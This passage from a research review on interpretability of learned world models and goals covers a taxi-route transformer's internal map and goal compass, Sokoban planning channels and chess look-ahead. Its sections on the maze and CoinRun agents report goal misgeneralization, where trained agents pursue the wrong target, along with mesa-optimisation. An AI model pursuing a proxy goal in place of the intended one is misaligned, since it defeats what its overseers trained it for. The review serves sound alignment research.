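Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk network, which has 48 layers and 1,600 dimensions. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the activations from rides passing through it and subtracting the average over all intersections. At layer 18, choosing the direction that best matched an activation identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

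The 2024 probe had already found that the network encodes the taxi's position. The new evidence is that the network uses this information. Suppose the taxi is one block west of its destination, so the right move is E. The researchers subtract the direction representing the taxi's intersection and add the one representing an intersection a block south of the destination. If the network relies on this representation, it should now choose N. For 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections where the test was possible, the edit worked in most of the scenes tried. In the 200 scenes used to tune it, the edit succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 8% for the directions of random intersections. Without an edit, the network never chose the new move.

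A map also needs streets, which here amount to a transition model, because a street determines where a move leads. Beckmann and colleagues tested for them in two ways:

- **By steering.** They inserted an intersection's direction into otherwise averaged activations, supplied a move, and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%.
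- **By probe.** They trained a linear probe for each of the eight compass moves to predict, from the activations during an ordinary ride, the intersection that the move would lead to. At intersections left out of the training, it was right for 89.2% of legal moves, including moves the taxi did not go on to make.

No experiment on Othello-GPT looked for the consequences of moves not yet played, so the probe result is a new kind of evidence. It also fits Ruthenis's prediction that one decoding method should work on parts of the map it was not fitted to. But it is less secure than the evidence for position, because the directions also encode latitude and longitude, and a probe might find some successors just by picking the nearest intersection to the north. The probe and steering tests can also disagree. As a smaller network trained, its steering score fell from 59% to 32% (counting the top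 five) while its probe score rose from 72% to 83%. Beckmann and colleagues trust the probe more, and suspect that the steering test's artificial set-up is a poor fit for some networks.

The steering test shows that the network can work out the taxi's new position once it has been given a move, which it needs to do anyway to keep track of the taxi. Neither test shows that it works out where a move would lead before choosing it. The network seems to find the new position by updating recent positions rather than by retracing the whole ride. When the researchers erased the position information stored at earlier moves, the position readout's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 14.8% on rides of about thirty moves. Erasing the record of the moves lowered it only to 99.0%.

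### Legal moves and the way to the destination

The network's choice of move depends on two mechanisms. In the first, the direction for the current intersection raises the scores of legal moves and lowers the others. Feeding the directions from layer 31 straight into the network's output step gives exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections.

Beckmann and colleagues call the second mechanism the *goal compass*. They sorted moments from the rides into 16 groups by the bearing from the taxi to its destination, averaged the activations in each group, and found a plane in which the bearing appears as an angle. This angle differs from the true bearing by a median of 18.1 degrees. When they set the angle to a bearing they chose, the taxi travelled that way over the next 12 moves, also with a median error of 18.1 degrees.

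Removing the plane altogether gave the clearest evidence of separation:

| Shortest distance to destination, in moves | 3–6 | 7–11 | 12–17 | 18–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches it, network unedited | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| Reaches it, compass removed | 68% | 54% | 38% | 23% |
| Reaches it, random plane removed | 100% | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| Moves that are legal, compass removed | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

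Without the compass, the taxi keeps to the streets but mostly fails to reach distant destinations. If the edit had damaged its ability to track its position, it would soon have made illegal moves. The hospital robot's engineers would hope for this result.

The separation is incomplete, because the destination affects how strongly the network represents the taxi's current position. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the ride the same and replaced a nearby destination with a distant one, the signal for the current position became weaker in 87% of cases. It is unclear what purpose this weakening serves. Changing the destination also changes how likely the ride up to that point is, which may be part of the cause.

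The compass is a goal representation, but nobody trained this network to reach the destination. In a random walk, the destination is just where the ride ended, and a ride that ended in the north is somewhat more likely to have gone north at any given corner. The destination therefore helps predict each turn, so a network can acquire a goal representation purely by learning to predict.

Another direction, *commit-to-goal*, controls how strongly the network steers toward the destination. The researchers found it by comparing rides that stopped at the destination with rides that passed through it. Without intervention, the network imitates the wandering routes in its training data, and its successful routes average 3.72 times the shortest possible length. Pushing the activations one way along this direction cut that average to 1.26 times, while the share of rides ending at the destination fell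 from 94.7% to 88.6%. Pushing them the other way raised the average to 4.64 times, and only 41.7% of rides ended at the destination.

Commit-to-goal counts as a value-like component because it steers behaviour towards one outcome. But it may be closer to the chess network's estimate of a player's strength, in this case an estimate of how direct the ride will be. Its effect on behaviour would be the same under both readings. Remarkably, a network trained only on aimless rides can drive nearly straight to an address after an edit along one direction.

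### Why a good map produced bad routes

The network fits 4,516 intersection directions into 1,600-dimensional activations, and 244 dimensions hold 90% of the directions' variance. A typical direction is only 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour (a cosine of about 0.67). This is the same superposition as in the toy examples, but with thousands of features instead of three, and Beckmann and colleagues could measure the interference it causes.

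When the taxi is at one intersection, the readout for that intersection's nearest neighbour is about two-thirds as strong as the readout for the true location. A true signal of 360, which is typical of slips from which the network recovers, is therefore about 120 stronger than the neighbour's. At 171, which is typical of the network's worst failures, the difference is only 57, so much less noise is enough to make the wrong intersection's readout stronger.

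The 2024 tests happen to produce the conditions in which the position signal weakens. The signal drops sharply when a ride has already taken 60 moves and still has 20 or more to go, and the endpoints used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Such moments make up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the map-drawing rides, but they account for 57% of the illegal moves. A single forced move does no particular harm, but repeated detours lead to the same situation because the least likely legal move nearly always points away from the destination.

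In a quarter of the illegal moves on the map-drawing rides, an intersection with an overlapping direction had a stronger signal than the true one. In 29%, the true intersection's signal was so weak that an unrelated intersection's was stronger. In another 24%, the true intersection still had the strongest signal, but the others together contributed enough to make an illegal move likely. Most of the rest came late in long rides, when a signal that promotes stopping was active. Removing the noise from the position dimensions cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

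The compression test measures how consistently the network continues two routes, rather than whether it places them at the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test, and in every pair the network had correctly placed both routes at the same intersection. The errors came later, in the continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination further away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. Early in training, a network that kept only 1.8% of its rides on the streets still scored 0.40, because its wrong continuations were consistent with each other. Papers that use this score as a measure of the map therefore need careful reading. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), for example, reports higher compression on the same taxi data as a sign of more consistent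 internal representations, but the gain could also mean that the network makes fewer errors in the continuations.

Many of the network's mistakes about which intersection the taxi is at do no harm, because the network groups intersections by their legal moves. The intersections fall into 104 sets with the same legal moves, and 91% of the intersections' directions are closer to the average for their own set than to the average for any other. The intersections most easily confused therefore tend to allow the same moves. If the taxi can go north or east from both, mistaking one for the other won't produce an illegal move, and the network can then use the recent positions it has stored to correct the error.

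This is the same kind of grouping that Vafa and colleagues found in 2025 and interpreted as a shortcoming of the world model. The taxi network also has directions that identify nearly every individual intersection. In the one training run that Beckmann and colleagues followed, the network learned which moves were legal well before it could tell intersections apart, and the grouping was tightest early in training. The grouping therefore probably does not start as protection from interference, but that protection may be a reason training preserves it.

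In a final check, the researchers added the direction for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the share of successful detour rides from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The network can evidently use its map better when it is given its correct position. But even with this help, more than a quarter of the detour rides failed, so losing track of position explains much of the fragility but not all of it.

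### Networks with a compass and hardly any map

The re-analysis undermines the inference from tangled routes to a tangled internal map, at least for the random-walk network. The behavioural findings still stand. Vafa and colleagues defined recovering a world model as generating exactly the sequences that the world allows. The network still doesn't meet that definition, and people who relied on it for directions would still get lost.

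Their verdict also looks right for the networks trained on efficient routes:

| Training rides | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection read correctly by probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections where the position edit usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
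| Median error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Success in the detour test | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The figures in the first row may underrate the shortest-path network, because a trained probe read position from it correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averaged directions. But editing along the probe's directions worked even less often than editing along the averaged ones, so the more accurate probe did not find a map that the network was using.

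Both of these networks have a working compass despite their poor maps. Together with the removal experiment, this is good evidence that the compass and the map are separate, since a network can lose its compass and keep its map, or learn a compass with very little map. It also shows that good routes are weak evidence of a good map, because the network that nearly always found the shortest way had one of the worst maps, while the one with the best map wandered.

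The difference comes largely from the training routes. The network trained with simulated traffic has the same architecture as the random-walk network and processed more training data, about 8.4 billion tokens compared with 4.7 billion. Efficient drivers seldom visit streets that lead the wrong way, so their routes provide less information about what would happen there. The training objective also matters. The highest street-probe score, 94.8%, came from a smaller random-walk network trained with the method of *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which also trains the network to predict its own next internal state.

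Manhattan is an easy case for finding a map inside a network. It has a few thousand states, a given move from an intersection always leads to the same next intersection, and the input gives the destination separately. Beckmann and colleagues also had the true map, so they could label every activation with the taxi's actual intersection. Without these labels, they could not have computed the 4,516 directions this way, and would have had to discover the intersections before asking how the streets connect them.

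## A maze-solving agent: finding and moving its goal

The taxi network received its destination as part of the input, which made its goal compass fairly easy to recognise as a goal. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often receive only a picture and a reward, so researchers have to work out what they are pursuing, if anything. The best-studied example is a network that steers a mouse through mazes and was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese.

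### Rewarded for cheese, drawn to a corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, to study *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in unfamiliar situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They define this precisely by comparing the probability of the agent's route if it were pursuing some reward with the route's probability under an arbitrary policy. If the first probability is higher but the route earns little of the intended reward, the agent has misgeneralised its goal, whereas an agent that just gets stuck has lost its skills.

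During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner of the maze. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the mouse often went to the corner anyway. Training with the cheese spread over a larger region made the mouse more likely to find it elsewhere, but the corner still attracted the mouse unless the region was quite large.

The same thing happened in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was elsewhere in later tests, the agent ran past it to reach the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them wherever they were.

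CoinRun also shows that a value function need not match an agent's preferences. The training method fits a value function alongside the policy. Langosco and colleagues found that its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there, and highest just before the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. If the value function were a guide to the agent's goal, the agent would have been expected to stop at the wall.

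### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. The network has 3.5 million weights and no memory, so it chooses each move from the current picture of the maze. About halfway through, it has 32,768 activations, divided into 128 *channels*. Each channel is a 16×16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the picture. By moving the cheese and looking at the grids, the researchers found 11 channels whose positive activations moved with it.

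They then replaced the activations in these channels with activations from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ. The researchers checked the mouse's most probable move at *decision squares*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner diverge. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was elsewhere.

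Another measure gave weaker results. Averaged over every square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with it elsewhere. For 11 other random channels, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. So the position of the cheese mattered only for the cheese channels, as expected, but more than two-thirds of their effect appeared even when the cheese had not moved. The cheese channels probably carry other information too, although the average also includes many squares where the cheese hardly affects the mouse's move.

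Editing the channels can also steer the mouse. When the researchers set a single activation in one of them, channel 55, to +5.5, the mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. The edit worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner. In the comments on a blog post of the same title by Turner, Grietzer and Mini (2023), one of the team guessed, without having measured it, that edits would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right.

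Mini and colleagues scored the edits by the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the shortest path to the target. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 for editing channel 55 and 0.695 for editing all 11 channels. Because these scores are per move, a mouse that made each correct move with probability 0.647 would follow a ten-move path without deviating only 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695. It could still reach the target by a less direct route. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the cheese.

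### Subtracting the cheese

The team's other method does not require anyone to identify channels. It uses a *cheese vector*, which they compute separately for each maze:

1. With the mouse at its starting square, run the network on a picture of the maze with the cheese in it and record the activations at the layer that contains the 11 channels.
2. Erase the cheese from the picture and record the activations again.
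3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first to get the cheese vector.
4. Subtract this vector from the activations at every move the mouse makes in that maze.

When the mouse is at the starting square, step 4 necessarily produces the exact activations for a maze without cheese. After the mouse moves, the arithmetic no longer guarantees this. The invented example below uses two activations instead of 32,768, and its cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1).

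| Mouse's position | With cheese | Without cheese | With cheese, after subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting square | (1, 3) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| further along | (2, 5) | (1, 3) | (1, 4) |

Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at decision squares. It could still find its way through the maze, and usually headed for the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made its moves incoherent, so general damage does not explain the change. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse more likely to seek the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first.

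Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese in that one place. This would explain both failures: the network already detects the cheese, so adding the vector adds no information, and subtracting the vector for one location does not affect detection of cheese in another. In most of the mazes the team shows, the edited mouse behaved as if the picture contained no cheese, though in a few it did not. One commenter pointed out that erasing the cheese from the picture would have the same effect. The blog post introduced the method as a way to change the mouse's goals, but nobody would describe erasing the cheese that way.

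Turner also made a "top-right vector" by extending a maze so that the mouse could reach a higher square in the corner, then subtracting the original maze's activations from those for the extended maze. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced the effects of both changes, so the attraction to the corner does not depend on the cheese signal.

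### Several goals, or one trade-off

In mazes that had a decision square and cheese outside the region where it was placed during training, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances together predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the path distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which one prevails.

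The researchers find the straight-line distance interesting because an agent that only wanted its reward soon would count steps and ignore how close the cheese looked. But the evidence for this effect is weak. Without the straight-line distance, accuracy falls only to 81.7%. Among the 13 maze networks compared, this distance had no weight in three and the opposite effect in one. Predictable behaviour also doesn't show that the mouse has several goals, since a single ranking that traded off cheese against the corner would make its choices predictable too.

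Later work on the same network gives better evidence of separate influences. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer each push the mouse up, right, down or left. These channels push toward the cheese when it is in the region where it appeared during training, but often push toward the top right when it is elsewhere. The network adds up these pushes, and the mouse moves in the direction with the largest total.

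This fits *shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, describes values as influences on decisions that rewarding events have reinforced and certain contexts activate. For example, if seeing a friend smile is rewarding, the thoughts that led to meeting them become stronger and grow into an influence in favour of friendship. *Broad picture of human values* describes these influences, or "shards", as heuristics attached to a learned world model. In the maze network, the position of the cheese would belong to the world model, and a shard might be a rule such as "if there is cheese nearby and it is close to the corner, go towards it".

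In the comments on the blog post, the team argued that the corner cannot be the mouse's single goal, because reaching the top-right 5×5 squares earned nothing in training unless the mouse then found the cheese. That is true, but the mouse could have earned the reward by following a single procedure of going to the corner and then looking for cheese. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested something close to this on one of the Langosco maze networks. They put the mouse in the top-right corner and the cheese in the bottom left. The mouse had less than a 10% chance of moving left, towards the cheese, and about a 51% chance of moving down. So in this maze at least, the mouse was not using the corner as a stop on the way to distant cheese, but it may still have learned to search for cheese only near the corner.

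If shard theory is right about networks like this one, their values will be harder to extract than their world models, as Ruthenis predicted. No single component would hold a network's values, so Wentworth's plan to retarget its search would have no single target to replace. A member of the team wrote in the comments that he did not think retargeting was very practical for highly capable AI and was more interested in how training produces motivations.

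### A place on the map or a target

Another commenter asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the cheese is. A team member replied that by "motivation" he meant everything in the computation that draws the mouse to a target, including the target's position. The commenter answered that editing beliefs would not give reliable control over a more capable agent, because its plans could depend on those beliefs in complicated ways.

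By this report's definitions, the 11 channels look more like a state representation than a goal representation. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the mouse usually ignored the false cheese, just as it tends to ignore real cheese there. So the channels can represent cheese that the mouse does not pursue, and later layers seem to determine whether the mouse pursues it. This evidence is not conclusive, because the channels might represent possible targets rather than objects in general. The two are hard to tell apart in these mazes because the mouse has no use for cheese except as a target.

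The channels may represent yellow rather than cheese, since nothing else in the picture is yellow. In another of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of that maze and concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one of the picture's colour channels.

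An obvious test is to reward a different object and see whether the same channels still track cheese. But a newly trained network would have no counterpart to channel 55 that researchers could identify by its number. If none of its channels tracked cheese, that might only mean that training had given it no reason to notice cheese. It would be better to train one network on mazes that contain both cheese and a key, with an instruction saying which to fetch. Cheese should also block the mouse's way whenever the key is the target, so that the network always needs to know where it is. The different interpretations then predict different results when the instruction is to fetch the key:

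| What the channel represents | What it tracks | What happens if researchers move its activity |
|---|---|---|
| where the cheese is | the cheese | the mouse avoids the false cheese and still heads for the key |
| the current target | the key | the mouse heads for the false location |
| cheese as a target | nothing | the mouse may head for the false location despite the instruction |

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a related test on a network that predicts other agents' goals from their behavior. The network has separate channels for an agent's beliefs and desires, and the researchers edit one channel at a time to see how the prediction changes. They caution that these edits alone do not show how the agent itself would respond if its beliefs or desires changed.

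The networks that Langosco and colleagues trained with cheese in the top-right square, or the top-right 2×2 squares, would also be useful to study because they did not pursue cheese outside the 5×5 corner region. If these networks still have channels that track cheese outside that region, those channels represent it without making the mouse pursue it.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some for one goal and others for two in succession. They then tested the agents on pairs of objects. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the pairs held out from fitting. This is consistent with a single ranking of the objects, but each preference is an average over 100 mazes, so the result does not rule out the dependence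 on distance that Mini and colleagues reported.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when the new goal shared no features with the old one. Retraining a cheese-seeking network on another object may therefore not settle the question, because a channel that still tracked cheese might be part of the old goal. Some of their agents avoid this problem because they trained with a distractor, an object that never earned any reward. Detecting the distractor would have helped these agents, if only to avoid mistaking it for the goal. Researchers could look for channels that track the distractor, then strengthen them and see whether the agent moves towards that object.

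## Sokoban: plan, transition model and value in the same activations

The maze network could succeed without planning, because the mouse could always walk back from a wrong turn. In the puzzle game Sokoban, mistakes are often permanent, so a player who considers only the next move soon gets stuck. The agent walks around a warehouse of eight by eight squares and has to push four boxes onto four target squares. It pushes a box by walking into it but cannot pull one, so a box in a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable.

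Several teams have studied a type of network that learned to play Sokoban well. Unlike the agents MuZero and Dreamer, it has no planning procedure or built-in model of the game. The network receives the layout of the level and a reward. The reward is 10 points for solving the level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing a box off a target, and −0.1 for every step.

The design dates from 2019 and has three layers of 32 channels. Each channel is a grid that matches the layout of the level, much as in the maze network. The layers update their channels with *kernels*, small blocks of weights that compute a square's new activation from the activations of that square and its neighbours. The same kernels apply at every square. The network has a memory because its activations carry over from one move to the next. It runs through all three layers three times before each move, and researchers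 call each run a *tick*.

The agent's behaviour suggests planning. If the researchers show it the first position ten times before letting it move, it solves 4.7% more levels. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) describes a level in which the agent paced around at the start, as if to gain time for computation, and took a more direct route when it had extra computation steps before its first move. But a network with many good heuristics might also benefit from extra computation.

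### Reading a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside one of these networks. They define planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result.

The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. For many squares, both answers were "never". The answers depend on what the agent does later, so the layout alone does not contain them. Probes that read only the activations at the square did far better than probes that read the layout. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

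With each tick, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels the network first represented a short route that was impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers held the agent still for the first five steps, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately with each tick.

To test whether the agent followed this plan, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could reach the boxes by a short or a long route. They added the probe's "never" vector along the short route and one of its direction vectors at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30% for random vectors of similar size. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route, and succeeded in 56% to 81%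 of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples in which the network replaced a bad route with a better one. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also reports a plan that affects behaviour, but its results could not rule out heuristics that span several moves. Settling the question required finding out how the network produces the arrows.

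### How a path grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure from the weights. They inspected all 96 channels by hand, after several standard interpretability methods had not helped. They found that 59 are *path channels*, which hold the plan. For example, a "box right" channel is highly active at a square if the agent is going to push a box right from there. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the plan can include two pushes from the same square at different times. Of the other 37 channels, eight mainly mark the targets, eight pick out the next move, and 21 have no pattern the researchers could identify.

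The following small, invented level shows how the plan develops. A wall lies below row C, and the agent can stand to the left of the box and above the grid.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | box | floor | floor |
| **B** | floor | wall | floor |
| **C** | floor | wall | target |

The box can reach the target by going right twice and then down twice. If the agent pushes it down twice instead, the box gets permanently stuck in the corner at C1.

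1. Kernels that read the layout respond to the box and the target. They activate "right" and "down" at A1, where the box is, and "down" at B3, because a push down from B3 would put the box on the target.
2. *Plan extension kernels* lengthen each path by a square. A push right from A1 would leave the box at A2, so "right" becomes active at A2. In the same way, "down" becomes active at B1. The path from the target grows backward. A push down from A3 would bring the box to B3, so "down" becomes active at A3.
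3. A push right from A2 would bring the box to A3, where the path from the target begins. The two paths join and become stronger. Meanwhile the lower path reaches C1 and turns right into the wall, which produces a negative activation.
4. The extension kernels carry negative activations as well as positive ones. They pass this one back to B1 and then to A1, where it weakens "down".
5. Channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square. "Right" is now stronger than "down" at A1 and suppresses it.

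| After step | Right at A1 | Right at A2 | Down at A3 | Down at B3 | Down at A1 | Down at B1 | Right at C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The numbers are made up, and in the real network these steps overlap. Similar channels produce the agent's path by copying the box's path, shifted one square because the agent stands behind the box, and adding a route from the agent to the box. The channels for the next move then select the direction that is active at the agent's square. After the move, the new layout triggers kernels that erase that step from the plan.

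Taufeeque and colleagues tested steps 4 and 5 by interfering with them. In one level they made the negative activations near a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the edit on moves from 512 levels, at points where part of a path had just lost more than half its activation next to a square with negative activations. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels but only 48.9% for the short-term ones. In the short-term channels, negative activations also come from competing paths and from heuristics for avoiding dead ends. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels that connect "down" and "right" left both routes active.

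### Clearing the memory and editing the path

The researchers also checked that the path channels hold the plan from one move to the next. They cleared a channel's memory by setting its earlier activations to zero and letting the network recompute them from a single observation.

| Memory cleared in | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| all 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
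| the 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Clearing path channels did about four times as much damage as clearing the same number of other channels. The test removes only what a channel carries over from earlier, so the 10.5% does not show that the other channels matter little. Every move depends on the channels that pick out the next move, even though those channels carry over hardly anything.

Taufeeque and colleagues showed this directly in a second test, where they edited the activations on 10,000 moves to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take.

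| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| next-move channels that cover the whole grid | 99.7% |
| next-move channels active at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| box and agent paths together | 88.1% |
| box paths | 86.3% |
| agent paths | 53.2% |
| box paths, using a probe | 82.5% |
| agent paths, using a probe | 20.7% |

The first two results are the least surprising, because those channels come just before the output. The agent paths scored lower partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was pushing one. The probes did worse than the channels because they also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. So the plan is real, but a probe trained to predict it showed only imperfectly where the network stores it.

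The kernels also explain why the network's paths fade after 10 to 15 squares in levels much larger than the 10×10 ones it trained on (where the outer squares are always walls). If the account is right, stronger kernels should sustain longer paths. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by a constant, and the network solved a 40×40 level that it had failed before. The first version of the paper gives the constant as 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4, but the later text gives 1.4 as the value that worked. The network's output step accepts only the original level size, so a small probe had to read off the moves. Even so, few interpretability results include a repair that follows from the explanation, and such a repair is close to what Shi and colleagues require at their highest level of evidence.

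### What the path activations mean

The extension kernels are the best candidate for a transition model in any network covered so far. They encode where a push leaves a box, and the negative activations at walls mark impossible pushes. The taxi network could compute where a move led, but nobody showed that it did so before choosing the move. In the Sokoban network, the predicted consequences determine which path the network keeps and therefore what the agent does.

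The kernels are only part of a transition model, as Taufeeque and colleagues say. They extend the routes of boxes and of the agent, but the analysis doesn't show that the network predicts a complete future board. The kernels are also tidy largely because a convolutional network has to apply the same kernel at every square. Othello-GPT, which doesn't have this constraint, needed separate rules for similar situations in different columns.

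The plan and the value are harder to tell apart. A high activation for "right" at A1 means that the agent is going to push the box right, and it also makes "right" beat "down". Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a *Q function*, a value function that scores each possible action in a state. Targets contribute positive activation and obstacles negative, the kernels spread both along the paths, and the strongest direction usually wins. Changing the ranking of the two directions at A1 would therefore change the plan. Harding's condition, that an edit to one piece of information should leave the others readable as before, cannot hold when the plan and the value are read from the same activation.

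A true Q function would also reflect the penalty of 0.1 per step and score a longer route to the same target lower, but the path activations do not reflect this penalty. The researchers built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with both routes already in its memory, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, which reached the target with a higher activation. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter route was two squares short, the network chose the shorter route.

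They conclude that the network takes whichever path connects first. In ordinary levels that is usually the shortest path, because the kernels extend a path by only a few squares per tick. The kernels for continuing straight also have larger weights than the kernels for turning, so the network tends to turn only when it cannot continue straight. Its preferences for short and straight routes are therefore in the kernels. If the hospital robot had such kernels, its predictions about corridors would still favour some routes over others even after its engineers deleted every ranking of destinations. A new planner built on those kernels would have the same bias.

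One level with an artificial starting memory is weak evidence about what the network values, and it concerns only the path activations. The network also has a value function with its own output. Taufeeque and colleagues think this output probably counts the active squares in the path channels, but they did not test this. If it does, it could reflect the length of a plan. The first version's claim that the learned value ignores the step penalty may be true of the mechanism that chooses a path but not of the value function's output.

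Taufeeque and colleagues have become more cautious about calling this a value function. The title of their first version, from June 2025, mentioned both a transition model and a value function. The title of the 2026 conference version refers to channels and kernels instead, and the abstract mentions only "part of a learned transition model". In the later text, they still argue that the path activations "bear similarities to an internal value function", and they list the differences. But shortly afterwards they refer to the network's "learned value function" without qualification, as evidence that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. The qualified statement fits the experiments better. The later version is also stronger because it reports the same kernels and the same competition between paths in four more networks.

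The goal may be easier to separate than the ranking. The targets are in different places in every level, so the search has to accept new ones, as Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search requires. A natural test would be to edit the channels that mark the targets, but this could only send boxes to other squares. There would be no single place in the network to specify a different objective, such as keeping boxes off the targets or using as few pushes as possible.

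Heuristics are the least understood part. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that some of the channels outside the plan hold heuristics for choosing moves, but for the 21 unlabelled channels, this mostly means that they could not explain what the channels do. Moving the agent one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle sometimes changes which plan the network picks, for no apparent reason. The researchers also cannot explain how the agent decides when to switch to another box before finishing the first.

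### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a separate search program, but the network plays well by itself. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied positions with a single winning line of play. They replaced the network's activations, one square at a time, with those from a slightly different position. Replacing them on the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Some attention heads carried information back from that square to the first move's landing square. They tested only one line of play per position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that the network processes both positions up to seven moves ahead and alternative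 lines, though this varies greatly with the position.

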